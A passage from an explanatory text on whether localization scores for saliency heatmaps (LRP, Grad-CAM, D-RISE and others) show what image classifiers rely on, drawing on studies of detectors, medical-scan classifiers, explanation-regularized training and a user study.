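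An accidental cue can also be part of the object. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) studies detectors, which predict a box as well as a class for each object. Its method, D-RISE, covers random parts of an image thousands of times and records how closely the detector's output still matches the original detection. In one example, the detector recognised a laptop largely by the Apple logo on it. A heatmap that marked only the logo would get a perfect μ, but the detector might miss a laptop of another make. Covering the logo would reveal that the detector relies on it.

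If the classifier relies on context and the score is still high, the mask may include some of that context. Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that the box around an aeroplane taking off contains a lot of background, so a faithful heatmap could score high even if the classifier responded to the sky.

If the score stays high with an outline, the heatmap is probably missing evidence. Planting a cue tests this directly, because the experimenter knows where the evidence is. Petsiuk and colleagues used synthetic markers to introduce biases into a detector and measured how well each method found them. D-RISE did better than the methods they adapted from image classification. A method that kept highlighting the object would fail this test even if its μ on ordinary photographs were high.

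#### Low scores

A coarse heatmap can score low even when the classifier relies on the object. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues explained a brain-scan classifier with class activation maps, not LRP. Pituitary tumours covered 1.4% of the image on average, which is less than one cell of the 8 × 8 grid in the network's last layer. Maps computed at that layer peaked on the tumour in 7.3% of these scans. Adding a 30 × 30 layer to the maps raised this to 27.7%.

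The classifier was the same in both cases, so the increase came from the method. But the share of relevance on the tumour hardly changed, rising from 1.63 to 1.70 times that of a uniform map. Resolution therefore explains part of the low pointing-game score but little of the weak concentration of relevance.

LRP calculates relevance for individual pixels, so it avoids this limit unless the analyst applies the flat rule in many layers. An incomplete mask can also lower LRP's score. Lapuschkin and colleagues measured more context relevance on ImageNet than on VOC, and when they inspected the images, they found that many ImageNet boxes covered much less of the object.

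Some faithful heatmaps of the brain scans may also have low scores. Gliomas and meningiomas, two other types of tumour, covered similar shares of the image (3.9% and 4.7%), and the classifier recognised both equally well. But the median concentration of relevance was 1.73 times that of a uniform map for gliomas and 4.20 times for meningiomas. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier may use swelling around gliomas, which the masks exclude. Gliomas also have indistinct edges, which could make the heatmap less precise. Changing the swollen tissue and measuring the effect on the class score would help to separate these explanations.

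Even a network trained with bounding boxes can use evidence outside the object. Petsiuk and colleagues found that detectors used ski poles to detect skis and a tap to detect a sink, although both lay outside the predicted boxes. In these cases, a low localization score for a faithful heatmap would be correct.

### Accurate classifiers with scores near zero

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compares 11 models on two sets of chest X-rays and one set of cat and dog images. It uses five attribution methods, none of them LRP. One X-ray task was to detect pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around a lung.

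The table shows how well the models separated the classes, measured as the chance that a model scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one. It also shows the range of relevance rank accuracy across all models and methods. On average, a random heatmap's relevance rank accuracy equals the fraction of the image that the mask covers.

| Images | Mask's share of the image | Separation of the classes | Relevance rank accuracy |
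|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1.4% | 0.77–0.87 | 0.009–0.033 |
| COVID-19 | 18.1% | 0.98–1.00 | 0.195–0.377 |
| Cats and dogs | 29.7% | 0.85–1.00 | 0.293–0.458 |

The pneumothorax scores are close to zero, but a random map would score only about 0.014. The best pneumothorax result is 2.4 times the score expected from a random map, compared with 2.1 and 1.5 times for the best results on the other two datasets. The worst result on the cat and dog photographs, 0.293, is no better than chance, even though it is much higher than any of the pneumothorax scores.

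Cedro and Chlebus offer two explanations for the pneumothorax scores: the small masks make the measure sensitive to slight errors, and the models may rely on cues outside the marked region. They favour using localization scores to audit medical classifiers because a classifier can be accurate while relying on such cues. But a heatmap unrelated to the classifier would score nearly the same, so these results are weak evidence that the models use the wrong cues.

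A second measure in the study suggests that the problem lies in the heatmaps. It averages the share of positive relevance inside the mask and the share of negative relevance outside it. A score of 0.5 means the mask holds the same share of the positive relevance as of the negative. Integrated gradients scored between 0.495 and 0.504 for every model on every dataset. Even for almost perfect classifiers, the sign of a pixel's relevance was therefore practically unrelated to whether the pixel lay on the object. Covering the marked part of the lung would better test whether the pneumothorax models rely on it.

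The study also tested whether larger models score better, and found that the largest model in a family scored highest in only 11 of 90 comparisons. Since the score depends on both the classifier and the attribution method, this result does not show whether the larger models rely less on the object or are harder to explain.

### Training a classifier to raise its score

Researchers can also change the classifier so that its heatmaps concentrate more on the object. The new classifier may rely more on the object, or it may have learned to produce better-looking heatmaps while using much the same evidence.

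*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* examines a ResNet-50 that distinguishes three types of brain tumour, using 3,064 scans from 233 patients. The researchers compared ordinary training with training that adds a penalty when flipping or cropping a scan does not change its heatmap in the same way. They used Grad-CAM, not LRP, and the penalty did not use the tumour masks.

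| Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of image segments (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localization scores rose, but the faithfulness tests gave mixed results. Insertion improved, deletion got worse and segment removal showed no change. The differences in insertion and deletion were smaller than the typical variation across the five groups of patients, so the penalty may have had no real effect on faithfulness. The researchers also ran each training setup only once per group, with one random seed.

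These tests compare each heatmap with its own classifier, so they do not show whether the retrained classifier relies more on the tumour. One could test that by covering the tumour for both classifiers and comparing the drop in the class score. This matters for this dataset because, according to earlier work cited in the study, tumour type can be predicted from cues outside the tumour, such as the choice of slice. For pituitary tumours, both classifiers were right more than 94% of the time, although less than 6% of the relevance lay on the tumour.

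#### Penalizing relevance on the background

The strongest case for training on heatmaps uses LRP. In *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, Bassi and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier called ISNet with a penalty on background relevance. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes the procedure. Masks identify the background of each training image, and the penalty grows with the magnitude of the positive or negative relevance there. LRP uses the box rule in the first layer and the ε rule in all the others. A similar penalty on gradient times input converged less reliably in very deep networks.

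The argument for the method is that relevance traces how each unit influences the next, so reducing the relevance that reaches the background should reduce the background's influence on the output. The basic rule's equivalence to gradient times input in a ReLU network without biases supports this. If a background pixel in such a network has a nonzero value but zero relevance under the basic rule, its gradient must be zero, so small changes to it don't affect the logit. The penalty therefore constrains the classifier as well as its heatmap, although the relation between relevance and gradient times input is only approximate for ISNet's combination of rules.

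An input with a gradient of zero can still affect the output when it changes by a larger amount. In the two-input network, x₁ has a gradient of zero, yet removing it raises the output from 3 to 4. Training on many different backgrounds makes such cases less likely for images like those in the training set, but an unfamiliar background could still affect the classifier's answer.

*Faster ISNet* describes ISNet's decisions as robust to background bias, which would mean that the classifier relies less on the background. The most direct test is to replace the background and check whether the classifier's answers stay the same. A high μ cannot show this reduced reliance, because the training penalized relevance outside the mask.

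The choice of rule also matters. In preliminary experiments, Bassi and colleagues could not make classifiers resistant to background bias by penalizing relevance computed with the γ or αβ rule. They attribute this to the γ rule neglecting negative evidence and the αβ rule lacking support from deep Taylor decomposition. Both explanations are debatable, because the γ rule reduces the weight of negative contributions without removing them, and the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0 can be derived from deep Taylor decomposition. If the penalties reduced background relevance in those experiments, they improved the heatmaps without changing what the classifier relied on.

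### Whether localization scores predict usefulness

Some people use heatmaps to decide whether to trust a classifier's answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether heatmaps with better localization help people make that decision. They showed 320 lay participants an image, the classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label. The study did not include LRP.

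Other participants saw a heatmap from a program that highlights the most conspicuous object in an image without using the classifier. Another group saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. The table gives the participants' average accuracy on a mix of ordinary images and images altered to fool the classifier.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
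|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, participants' performance did not differ significantly among the three kinds of heatmap, so they did about as well with a map that ignored the classifier. On dog breeds, participants who saw Extremal Perturbation heatmaps did significantly worse than those who saw no explanation.

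Localization scores barely predicted which heatmaps people would use successfully. Nguyen and colleagues compared the scores with participants' accuracy on ordinary images that the classifier had labelled correctly. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.22 for overlap with the object's box. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. For Grad-CAM on dog images and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

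The correlations may be weak partly because the heatmaps often highlighted the main object whether the label was right or wrong. A heatmap that marks a dog does not help someone decide which of two similar breeds it is, even if the classifier relied on the dog. The weak correlations are therefore not evidence that the heatmaps were unfaithful. They also come only from images the classifier labeled correctly, so they do not show whether better localization helps people notice a classifier's mistakes.
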